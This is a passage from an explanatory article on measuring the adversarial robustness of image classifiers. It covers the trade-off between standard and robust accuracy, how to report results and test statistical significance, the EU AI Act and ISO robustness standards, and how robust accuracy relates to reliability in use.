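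The matched comparison comes closer to measuring the accuracy lost to robust training itself, but 94 of its 184 matches are approximate. Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of WideResNet-70-16, a popular design for robust networks, and used the smaller WideResNet-40-8's 95.34% instead. If the larger design would score higher, the true loss is greater than the table shows. On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches may overstate the loss, since the ten exact matches give a smaller gap, although those ten could just be better models. The matching also does not account for additional training data, which about a quarter of the robust models on the two ℓ∞ CIFAR lists used.

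The ImageNet row is the most reliable because all 30 of its matches are exact and 29 of the robust models used no additional data. The 8.5-point figure may still be a little low, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from the original training recipes rather than from later, improved ones.

These averages mix old models with new ones. The ten most robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list have a mean standard accuracy of 93.65%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The same gap on CIFAR-100 is 21.2 points. A few robust models beat their matched counterparts, but never by more than 0.40 points.

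### How far larger training runs could go

Bartoldson and colleagues reached the top of the leaderboard partly through sheer scale, and they tried to predict how far scale could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million adjustable weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. For perfect synthetic images, the formula they fitted has this form:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

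$L$ is a loss that combines performance on unaltered and attacked images, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain if $N$ and $D$ were unlimited. Lower image quality raises $E$ and changes how much additional images help.

The fit was useful for choosing a network's size. A network sized this way, with 79 million weights, reached 93.11% standard and 71.59% robust accuracy. An earlier network with 267 million weights and the same computing budget had reached 93.25% and 70.69%.

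In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the forecast extrapolates almost a billionfold beyond it. The forecast is also based on one family of networks and one data set, and a better training method could make it obsolete.

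Bartoldson and colleagues then estimated human accuracy from the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. If people could label the other 7,371 correctly, the three human labellers would average 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, and GPT-4 would get 85.31%. The labellers did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so the attack had made the images harder for people.

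The human average of 90.46% is strikingly close to the forecast, but the match could easily be partly luck. The attack targeted the network, so people might do worse against changes designed to fool humans. Without the 727 images that no longer fitted their labels, the human average would be 96.46%, so those images account for much of the apparent ceiling.

Those 727 images are also a problem for the argument from class separation. On many of them, most of the people agreed with the network's wrong answer. A change of 8 brightness levels can evidently make a picture of one class look to people like another, even though no two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are within 54 levels of each other. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such images too. If so, adversarial training teaches networks some wrong labels, which could be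 another reason they lose standard accuracy.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary network

Developers can also recover some standard accuracy by combining two networks. Suppose that the ordinary network gives class $i$ the probability $a_i$ and the robust one gives it $r_i$. The mixed classifier picks the class with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,a_i + \alpha\, r_i$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the robust network has somewhat more say. The table follows a photograph of a cat in two invented cases.

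| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered: ordinary network | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Unaltered: robust network | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Unaltered: mixture | **0.64** | 0.30 |
| Attacked: ordinary network | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Attacked: robust network | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Attacked: mixture | **0.51** | 0.46 |

On the unaltered photograph, the robust network is wrong, but the ordinary network is confident enough in the correct class to make the mixture right. Under attack, the ordinary network is completely wrong, but the robust network's probabilities keep the mixture right. Even in the worst case, where the ordinary network puts all its probability on one wrong class, the mixture is right if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.67 here. The method therefore depends on a robust network that has high confidence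 when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong.

*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) proves a related guarantee. It requires the robust network to classify the unaltered image correctly, and it requires a limit on how fast that network's output can change near the image. For real networks, this limit is estimated with a search much like PGD, which can miss the steepest change. The theorem therefore helps explain why mixing works but doesn't certify a particular classifier.

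RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes two mixtures. Adaptive Smoothing uses an additional network to control the mixing, and MixedNUTS needs no further training. The top row shows a robust network that has the same basic design as the mixtures' robust halves and was trained on the same number of synthetic images, 50 million.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 93.25% | 70.69% |
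| Adaptive Smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |

Adaptive Smoothing has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model of any classifier on that list, at 4.27 points. Bunzel credits this to MixedNUTS, but the figure matches Adaptive Smoothing's accuracy. Compared with the robust network alone, Adaptive Smoothing classifies 198 more of the 10,000 test images correctly when they are unaltered and 263 fewer under attack. MixedNUTS has a better trade-off, with 194 more correct when the images are unaltered and 98 fewer under attack. Both methods have to run two large networks for every image.

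## Reporting the two figures together

To compare two classifiers by their standard and robust accuracy, a reader also has to know which changes the tester allowed, which attacks the tester ran and with what settings, how many images the test covered, what each percentage is a share of, and what extra data the developers trained on. To judge how much accuracy a classifier lost in becoming robust, the reader also needs the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design.

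### A complete results table

Every network in the invented table below is a WideResNet-28-10. The tester used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and attacks with full knowledge of the network. Each percentage is a share of all 10,000 images. An image counts as correct under attack only if the network correctly classifies the original and every attacked version.

| Network | Extra training images | Standard accuracy | After AutoAttack | After adaptive attacks too |
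|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, more data | 20 million | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust A | none | 86.4% | 54.8% | 54.6% ± 1.0 |
| Robust B | 20 million | 92.1% | 67.1% | 66.9% ± 0.9 |
| B with a denoising filter | 20 million | 91.7% | 69.0% | 65.8% ± 0.9 |

The network column includes any added component, because a filter like the one in the last row can cause a standard attack to miss adversarial examples. The table also has a column for extra training images, because B's advantage over A may come from the data rather than the training method.

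Standard accuracy is most informative when the table includes an ordinary network trained on the same images. Against that baseline, robust training lowered A's standard accuracy by 9.2 points and B's by 4.3. B's drop would appear to be only 3.5 points if it were compared with the ordinary network trained without extra data. Published tables often omit these ordinary networks, and Bunzel could find no accuracy figure for an ordinary version of one popular robust design.

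The AutoAttack column can be compared with other papers, since many use the same test. The last column adds attacks designed for each network and gives the robust accuracy to quote, because the lowest figure is the tightest upper bound. The filter seems to add 1.9 points under AutoAttack, but with the added attacks, B with the filter scores 1.1 points lower than plain B.

Below such a table, the tester should list each attack's settings, including the number of steps, the step size, the number of random starts and the loss, because test settings can change the score. To save computing time, Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested CIFAR-10 networks on a quarter of the test images, ran 40 attack steps instead of 100 and left out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Wang estimates that these changes make robust accuracy about half a point higher than on RobustBench. For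 example, Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores 74.1% in this test and 73.71% on the leaderboard.

Wang discloses the settings and retested the older networks in the same way. The new method replaces a network's last layer with one that picks the class whose typical internal representation is nearest, and it raises the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4%. Comparing 76.4% with the leaderboard's 73.71% would overstate the gain as 2.7 points instead of 2.3. The list of settings also needs an unusual entry, how the images are batched, because the method computes its typical representations partly from the other images in the same batch. The label it gives one image can therefore depend on the others.

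Denominators need the most care when a paper reports attack success rates. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, uses two. It divides by the images the model classified correctly before the attack when any wrong label counts as a success, and by all the images when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

### How much of a difference could be chance

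A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy $a$, written as a fraction, on $n$ images, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 73.71% on 10,000 images, the square root is 0.0044 and the margin is about ±0.9 points. On 1,000 images, the margin would be about three times as wide, at ±2.7 points. Scionis and colleagues' 2026 CIFAR-10 results use 1,000 images, so their 66.5% could be three points too high or too low. Wang's 74.1%, measured on 2,500 images, has a margin of ±1.7 points.

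The margin covers only the chance variation in which images were chosen for the test set. It doesn't cover harmful changes that the attack missed, which can matter more. For example, the best network with MeanSparse had a margin of ±0.8 points on its AutoAttack accuracy, but a stronger attack lowered that accuracy by 2.2 points. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, because the margin for one trained network doesn't include the variation between runs.

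#### Two models on the same images

In the invented table, plain B beats B with the filter by 1.1 points, or 110 images. Both networks were tested on the same 10,000 images, so only the images that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't help to tell them apart. If the tester had used a separate random sample for each network, the margin on the difference would have been ±1.3 points, and the lead could have been chance.

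| | Filter version correct | Filter version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain B correct | 6,435 | 255 |
| Plain B wrong | 145 | 3,165 |

Write $b$ for the number of images that only the first network gets right and $c$ for the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy and its approximate margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Here the difference is 1.1 ± 0.4 points, so the filter very probably does harm. The corresponding statistical test, McNemar's test, calculates how likely a split as uneven as 255 to 145 would be if each disagreement were a coin toss.

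The same calculation matters for Wang's results. The gain from 74.1% to 76.4% is about 58 images out of 2,500. If the two accuracies are treated as coming from separate samples, the gain is 2.3 ± 2.4 points, so it could be zero. If the old and new versions disagree on 250 images, the margin shrinks to ±1.2 points. They probably disagree on few images, since Wang kept the network's existing weights and trained only the new final part. But Wang doesn't report the number of disagreements, and the two accuracies aren't enough to work it out.

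Wang's smallest reported gain is 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, or about 10 of the 2,500 images. That gain would be distinguishable from chance only if the two versions disagreed on about 20 images or fewer. Testers can let readers check this by publishing whether each network classified each image correctly under attack.

A paired comparison can't correct for a weak attack either. Ordinary gradient-based attacks fail against the new layer because it switches abruptly, so Wang designed a special attack for it and added Square Attack as a check. The 76.4% figure would top the RobustBench list if confirmed, but so far it has been measured on only a quarter of the test images, using attacks chosen by the defence's developer.

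### Accuracy at every budget

A table for one budget gives one point on each network's curve of accuracy against budget. To draw the whole curve, a tester can take each image and look for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds. Dong and colleagues do this by binary search. If an attack succeeds with a change of 8 brightness levels, fails with 4 and succeeds with 6, the smallest successful budget lies between 4 and 6.

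Dong and colleagues found that the curves cross for two CIFAR-10 networks, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and one trained by TRADES. The attack in the second row is the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD.

| ℓ∞ budget | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| 0.031 (8/255) | 48.3% | 56.8% |
| 0.05 | lower | higher |
| 0.15 | higher | lower |

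The ranking reverses twice, once below 8/255 and once between 0.05 and 0.15. A reader who saw only the 8/255 row would conclude that TRADES is better by 8.5 points and miss both reversals.

The crossing at the smaller budget probably matters more in practice. A budget of 0.15 is 38 brightness levels, enough for an attacker to make the two closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes identical. No classifier can get both right, so some errors at that budget are unavoidable. But a user who expects only tiny changes may be better off with Mądry and colleagues' network.

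Reporting robust accuracy at a single budget can also make a defence's side effect look much smaller or larger than it would at another budget. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied defences that keep attackers from reconstructing the faces in a network's training data. They estimate that each percentage point of reduced leakage goes with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the change they allowed.

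Curves also help check the attack, since one that levels off above zero is a sign of masked gradients. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries as well. If that curve is still falling at the end, the tester stopped the attack too early. A flat end is weaker evidence that the attack was adequate, because the curve can level off when the attack is stuck.

### Merging the two figures into one score

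It is tempting to rank classifiers by the average of standard and robust accuracy. But a network with 90% and 60% and another with 80% and 70% both average 75%, although they suit quite different users. The average also contains a weighting that nobody has argued for. Robust accuracy is standard accuracy minus boundary error, so

$$\frac{\text{standard} + \text{robust}}{2} = \text{standard accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{boundary error}$$

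A mistake on an unaltered image therefore counts twice as much as a correct answer that an attacker can flip.

A weighted average makes more sense if the weight stands for something. Suppose that attackers alter a share $w$ of the inputs, always in the most harmful way allowed, and leave the rest alone. The share of correct answers in use is then

$$(1-w)\times\text{standard accuracy} + w\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

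The plain average corresponds to $w = 0.5$, which assumes that attackers alter half of all inputs. Wang's change to Bartoldson and colleagues' network lowers standard accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9% and raises robust accuracy by 2.3 points, so the plain average rises from 83.9% to 84.2%. By the weighted formula, however, the change reduces total mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 44% of inputs.

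Few systems face that many attacks, but a mistake under attack may do far more harm than an ordinary one, as when a filter lets malware through. A much smaller share of attacks could then justify the change. Users can do this calculation with their own estimates of $w$ and of the harm from each kind of mistake, but only if the paper reports both accuracies and not just the merged score.

### What the EU AI Act requires

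For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 15* will require providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and to declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 15 doesn't explicitly require the same declaration for robustness, but Article 13, which sets out what the instructions must contain, covers robustness and cybersecurity as well.

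The EU AI Act divides the subject differently from researchers. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which is closest to accuracy under shift. The next paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples, so a provider looking for the legal counterpart of robust accuracy should look there first. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) set out to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

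Article 15 names no metric, budget or threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single test could suit every system, and compares two published studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers attacked a kidney-cancer classifier with six methods, each at three strengths. In the other, a second team trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams were measuring robustness, but a classifier's accuracy under attack doesn't show how well it works on images from another country, or vice versa.

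A recital adds that providers should communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). Recitals explain the law but aren't binding. If attacks on the system were likely, declaring 95% accuracy without mentioning that invisible changes to the input can reduce it to zero would fit that aim badly.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

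Lawmakers gave the late technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) also carries over a rule from the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them.

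### Standards for measuring robustness

Standards are supposed to provide the details that the Act leaves out. A provider who follows a harmonised European standard, one written to support the Act, is legally presumed to have complied.

The main international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks is ISO/IEC 24029. ISO (2021) published Part 1 as an overview of existing methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, the kind of proof behind certified robust accuracy. In December 2025, ISO (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, for comment. Its definition of stability matches the usual one in research.

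For one of its main methods, the draft requires a tester to measure performance under normal and altered conditions and to call the system robust if the drop is smaller than a threshold. The tester must justify the threshold and fix it beforehand, which is a good rule because it stops a provider from choosing one that the system has already passed. But the drop, like relative mCE, means little unless standard accuracy is reported with it.

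The draft's two-sentence passage on measuring adversarial robustness proposes the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum change to the input, and gives the one-step attack FGSM and the many-step attack PGD as examples of suitable methods. The choice of attack can decide whether a system passes. If the largest allowed drop in accuracy were 35 points, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would pass under FGSM, with a drop of 31.2 points, and fail under twenty steps of PGD, with a drop of 41.5. The passage also doesn't require attacks adapted to the system's defences, so a network with masked gradients could pass easily.

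European standards for accuracy and robustness are still changing. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had been working on a single document for both, prEN 18229-2. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA's *10 robustness guideline* (2025), described it as the future foundational standard for assessing them. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5), both starting on 4 August 2026. DIN also still lists the joint draft, with a date of January 2027, so it isn't clear whether the new parts will replace it.

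Another draft, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples; StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* summarises its scope. If this division remains, a provider may have to document standard accuracy, accuracy under shift and robust accuracy under three different standards, and a buyer who wants to compare them may have to compile the figures.

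## Whether robust accuracy is the same thing as reliability

In engineering, reliability concerns whether a system keeps working in use. For a classifier, that depends on the inputs it receives and how long it has to run, as well as on its standard and robust accuracy. Many people use the word more broadly, and would call any classifier "reliable" if it had high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy.

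Robust accuracy and reliability can easily differ. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0% still labels about 95% of photographs correctly when nobody tampers with them. And a high robust accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability, because the system may receive inputs unlike those in the test set.

### How standards bodies and researchers use the words

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risks, takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723. It defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Only the definition of reliability specifies a length of time and holds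 the conditions fixed.

In its framework, NIST uses "robustness" and "generalizability" as synonyms and extends them to unanticipated uses, which no fixed perturbation set can cover. It discusses adversarial examples under security, as the EU AI Act does. NIST's "robustness" is therefore closer to accuracy under distribution shift than to robust accuracy. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change.

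ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, defines reliability much more briefly as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The wording originated outside AI. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical terms, uses the same wording for the Internet of Things and traces it to a 2018 standard. The definition doesn't mention time or operating conditions. By this definition, robust accuracy looks a lot like reliability, since it counts answers that are consistent (stable) and intended (correct).

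ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a draft outline for a future standard, quotes the short definition but reintroduces time by adding the term "reliability level" for failure-free operation over a specified period under stated conditions. The draft also states that assessing reliability does not determine whether an output is factually correct or robust. This is odd, because users would often call a wrong answer a failure. One of the draft's own examples of a reliability failure is an AI assistant that proposes overlapping meetings. The assessor evidently has to decide first what counts as a failure, and for a classifier the natural choice is a wrong label.

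Researchers use these terms even less consistently. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised about 370 papers and concluded that robustness is ill-defined. The general definition they report is about errors in a model's internal parameters, not changes to its input. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe robustness as "stable and reliable performance" across many conditions, which makes reliability part of robustness. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, instead treat adversarial robustness as one of five parts of reliability.

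### One idea or two

There is a reasonable case for treating the terms as near-synonyms. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, sum up their view in a conceptual equation:

$$\text{reliability} = \text{generalisability} \times \text{robustness}$$

Robust accuracy has the same form, since it equals standard accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. It is also a measure of reliability when the operating conditions include an attacker who alters every input in the most harmful way allowed, and the inputs come from the same source as the test set. Robust accuracy is then the chance that the classifier gets the next input right.

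But few systems work under those conditions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much the same team as Zhao's, points out that every practical application tolerates some risk. Users need to know how often failures happen, and a worst-case test shows only that a failure is possible. Dong and colleagues compare this to an old distinction in software engineering between debug testing, which looks for as many faults as possible so that developers can fix them, and assessment testing, which estimates how often the finished product will fail. An adversarial attack resembles debug testing because it searches for a failure regardless of how likely anyone is to encounter it.

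Rare failures matter when there is a real attacker, but even then robust accuracy doesn't account for how often attacks occur or which inputs they target. It seems better to treat robust accuracy as one piece of evidence about reliability rather than as a synonym for it.

### How often each kind of input occurs

Software reliability depends on both the program and how it is used. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, as reproduced by the software-analysis toolmaker Squoring, defines it as the probability that software will not cause a system failure for a specified time under specified conditions. According to a note to the definition, the inputs determine whether users encounter existing faults.

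Suppose that a classifier fails on 1% of inputs of kind A, such as daylight photographs, and on 40% of inputs of kind B, such as night photographs. If 5% of the inputs in use are of kind B, the overall failure rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 2.95\%$$

If half of them are of kind B, it is 20.5%. The classifier is the same in both cases, and only its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it receives, has changed.

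The better of two classifiers can also depend on the profile. A second classifier that fails on 5% of each kind of photograph is worse than the first when night photographs make up 5% of use, equal to it when they make up about 10%, and far better when they make up half.

Robust accuracy also has a profile, but it reflects how often each kind of input appears in the test set rather than in use. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in each of its ten classes, while hardly any camera in use would photograph frogs as often as cars. Zhao and colleagues note that developers often balance their data this way on purpose, so that the classifier learns every class well.

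### How long the system has to run

Let $\lambda$ be the chance of failure on each input. If failures are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ inputs without one is

$$(1-\lambda)^n$$

| Failure rate per input | Chance of 100 inputs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2.95% | 5% |

A camera system with 99% standard accuracy that classifies one image a second would more likely than not make a mistake within two minutes. The best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, so if an attacker altered every image, the network would have about a 5% chance of classifying ten independent images in a row correctly.

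Inputs often don't fail independently. Neighbouring video frames, for example, look alike and tend to fail together. If the 100 inputs were ten scenes of ten nearly identical frames, and each scene either passed or failed as a whole, the chance of no failure at $\lambda = 1\%$ would be 90% instead of 37%, but any failure would last longer. Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are the same in both cases, so a user can't tell from either one which case to expect.

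According to a definition collected by arc42, a project for software architects, software does not wear out, so limits on its reliability come from faults or from changes in its surroundings. A classifier can thus become less reliable over time without changing. In the earlier example, a shift from 5% to 50% night photographs multiplies the failure rate by seven. *Reliability*, an entry in an online handbook of trustworthy AI, also uses time to distinguish reliability from robustness.

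A system's surroundings include other software. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that calls the latest version of a language model over the internet. An update may improve the model but still break the system, because the answers are no longer in the format the system requires. No robustness test of the old model would have revealed this, but the system's operators can use the record of past updates to estimate how often such updates arrive.

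Engineers who want a reliability figure therefore often start from logs of failures in use. The ISO/IEC draft describes work by Jie Min and colleagues on self-driving cars, which counted as a failure any event where the test driver had to take over. Different statistical curves fitted different companies' records, possibly because of differences in traffic, speed and sample size. In another example, a bank's rule-processing software had passed extensive tests, but its chance of running for one hour without failure was $10^{-8}$. Its developers then set a target of an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without failure and found 45 more potential failures to fix.

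Ordinary testing quickly becomes impractical when failures are rare. If a classifier passes $n$ independent tests without an error, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After ten thousand tests, that bound is about 0.03%. Corso and colleagues mention that aviation can require failure rates as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours.

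### Weighting local robustness by use

Zhao and colleagues try to get more out of a limited test set by testing the space around its inputs and weighting the results by the operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into $m$ small cells. Let $\mathrm{Op}_i$ be the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the chance that the classifier gets a random input from that cell wrong. The failure rate in use is then

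$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

The daylight and night photographs are a version of this with two cells. Zhao and colleagues estimate the terms as follows.

1. Find the smallest distance between any two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each should have only one correct label.
2. Estimate $\mathrm{Op}_i$ from how densely the data lie around the centre of the cell.
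3. Give the cell the label of the data points in it. If it has none, use the label that the classifier itself predicts most often there. If it has points with different labels, set $\lambda_i$ to 1.
4. For the other cells, draw random inputs from the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
5. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the results.

The local score $\lambda_i$ is an average. If 1% of the inputs in a cell cause errors, the cell adds 1% of its weight to the failure rate. A worst-case test would count the whole cell as a failure. The score also measures correctness, not just stability. Zhao and colleagues explain why with the example of a classifier that always answers "dogs", which is perfectly stable but wrong whenever the input isn't a dog.

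#### Six assumptions

The model depends on six stated assumptions:

- The estimates of the $\lambda_i$ and $\mathrm{Op}_i$ are all independent of one another.
- Different classes lie some minimum distance apart, and the existing data are enough to estimate it.
- The data are a random sample from the operational profile.
- All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label.
- In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing.
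- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

Zhao and colleagues also treat successive inputs as independent. They acknowledge that several of these assumptions may fail and suggest ways to relax some of them. The third assumption is the easiest to replace, because a developer can estimate the profile from unlabelled inputs recorded in use.

The fifth has a more serious gap. With ten classes, a classifier that is right on 20% of a cell does better than random guessing, but its most common answer there may still be wrong. Step 3 would take that wrong answer as the true label and count the classifier as correct whenever it gave that answer. Such cells are hard to spot because, by definition, they contain no labelled data.

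#### What the estimates mean

Zhao and colleagues tested the full method on points in a square, taken from a public Siemens challenge, and a simplified version on two image datasets.

| Data | Test error | Average failure rate of the cells | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

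The last two columns differ only in the weighting. For the points, weighting raises the failure rate because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where the data are dense. For MNIST, weighting lowers the rate by two thirds, so the classifier must fail mostly in cells where inputs rarely fall.

The CIFAR-10 estimate of 23.4% is almost three times the test error of 8.5% because it also includes tests on randomly altered inputs around each sample. If the data are a random sample from the operational profile, as the third assumption requires, the test error is already a fair estimate of how often the network would fail on photographs in use. The larger figure is closer to the failure rate the network would have if real inputs varied in that random way, and nobody has shown that they do.

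The confidence limit for the points also has a problem. Zhao and colleagues list a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.490%, but their formula gives about 0.88% with that variance. The published limit is right only if the listed number is a standard deviation. Both limits are well below the 1.80% from ordinary testing, so neither is a safe upper bound on failures.

#### Why the method is hard to scale

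The square needed 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. Even if each of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values were divided into only five intervals, there would be $5^{3072}$ cells, a number with 2,148 digits.

For images, Zhao and colleagues therefore used a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided that smaller space into cells. They tested only the most heavily used cells, 23,000 of them for CIFAR-10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, this took about 43 hours of computing. The image estimates also come without a variance, so they have no confidence limits.

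Leaving out cells requires an assumption about how often they fail. As a cautious rule, Zhao and colleagues suggest testing cells until they cover, say, 99% of use and counting the rest as failures. The choice of coverage can change the estimate a lot. If the 23,000 cells covered only 90% of use and failed at an average of 23.4%, the cautious estimate would be about 31%. They report the number of cells but not the share of use those cells cover.

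### When robust accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy in use

The simplest version of the model, which Zhao and colleagues call naive, drops the cells and averages the local scores around the test inputs. If both measures cover the same changes, robust accuracy can't exceed that average, because an input counts towards robust accuracy only if every altered version is classified correctly, and then its local score is also 100%.

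The same reasoning gives a lower bound on accuracy in use. Suppose that an original input $x$ with correct label $y$ reaches the system as $x'$, perhaps altered by an attacker, a dirty lens or nothing at all. Three conditions have to hold:

- The originals come from the operational profile.
- Every $x'$ is in the perturbation set $P(x)$.
- No change alters the correct label, so $y$ is still right for $x'$.

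If the classifier is right on everything in $P(x)$, it must be right on $x'$. Therefore

$$\Pr[f(x') = y] \;\ge\; \Pr[f(z) = y \text{ for every } z \in P(x)]$$

The left side is accuracy in use, and the right side is robust accuracy on the operational profile. The argument doesn't depend on who chooses the changes or how often they occur. For the ten photographs from the start, accuracy in use would be at least 60% whatever the changes. It would be at most 90%, because the cat photograph always gets the wrong label.

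#### If a condition fails

Suppose robust accuracy is 90% on daylight photographs and 20% on night photographs. A test set with 5% night photographs gives a published figure of 86.5%. If half the photographs in use are taken at night, the guaranteed minimum is 55%, so the published figure is not a lower bound. A tester can fix this by reporting robust accuracy for each kind of input, so that users can apply their own weights. A user who doesn't know the weights can still use the lowest figure, 20%, as a lower bound for any mixture of the two.

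When the other two conditions fail, the minimum accuracy falls more gradually. If a share $q$ of the inputs in use have changes outside the perturbation set, or changes that alter the correct label, accuracy in use is at least robust accuracy minus $q$. For example, if robust accuracy is 65% and there is fog outside the perturbation set on 10% of days, accuracy in use is at least 55%, provided each day has the same number of inputs.

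A tester who wants a guaranteed minimum also needs certified robust accuracy, because empirical robust accuracy is only an upper bound. The minimum is the certified figure minus a margin for sampling error. For the small CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% certified accuracy on 10,000 images, that margin is about 0.9 points, so the minimum is roughly 31.3%.

That minimum is valid, but the network's accuracy in use can be much higher. If nobody alters the photographs, it should be close to the standard accuracy of 44.73%. The minimum is therefore most useful to someone who expects attacks, or who has to promise a level of accuracy without knowing which of the allowed changes will occur. The ordinary network's robust accuracy of 0% gives no useful minimum.

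### Whether one measure predicts the others

Reliability and robust accuracy could still go together in practice, even though they mean different things. If networks that resist attacks also coped better with new hospitals and knew when they were likely to be wrong, a tester could use one figure as a rough guide to the rest. Corso and colleagues tested this on the camera-trap, satellite and tumour images from WILDS, with 521 models, 287 of which they trained themselves. They gave each model five scores between 0 and 1, with higher being better:

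- **Standard accuracy:** measured on images from familiar sources.
- **Robustness to shift:** accuracy on shifted images divided by standard accuracy, averaged over three shifts.
- **Adversarial robustness:** accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, divided by standard accuracy.
- **Calibration:** how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Detection of foreign inputs:** how well the model's outputs separate images of the right kind from images that have nothing to do with the task.

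For each pair of scores, they then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. The table gives the values for adversarial robustness.

| Adversarial robustness compared with | Camera traps | Satellite images | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Robustness to shift | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Calibration | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
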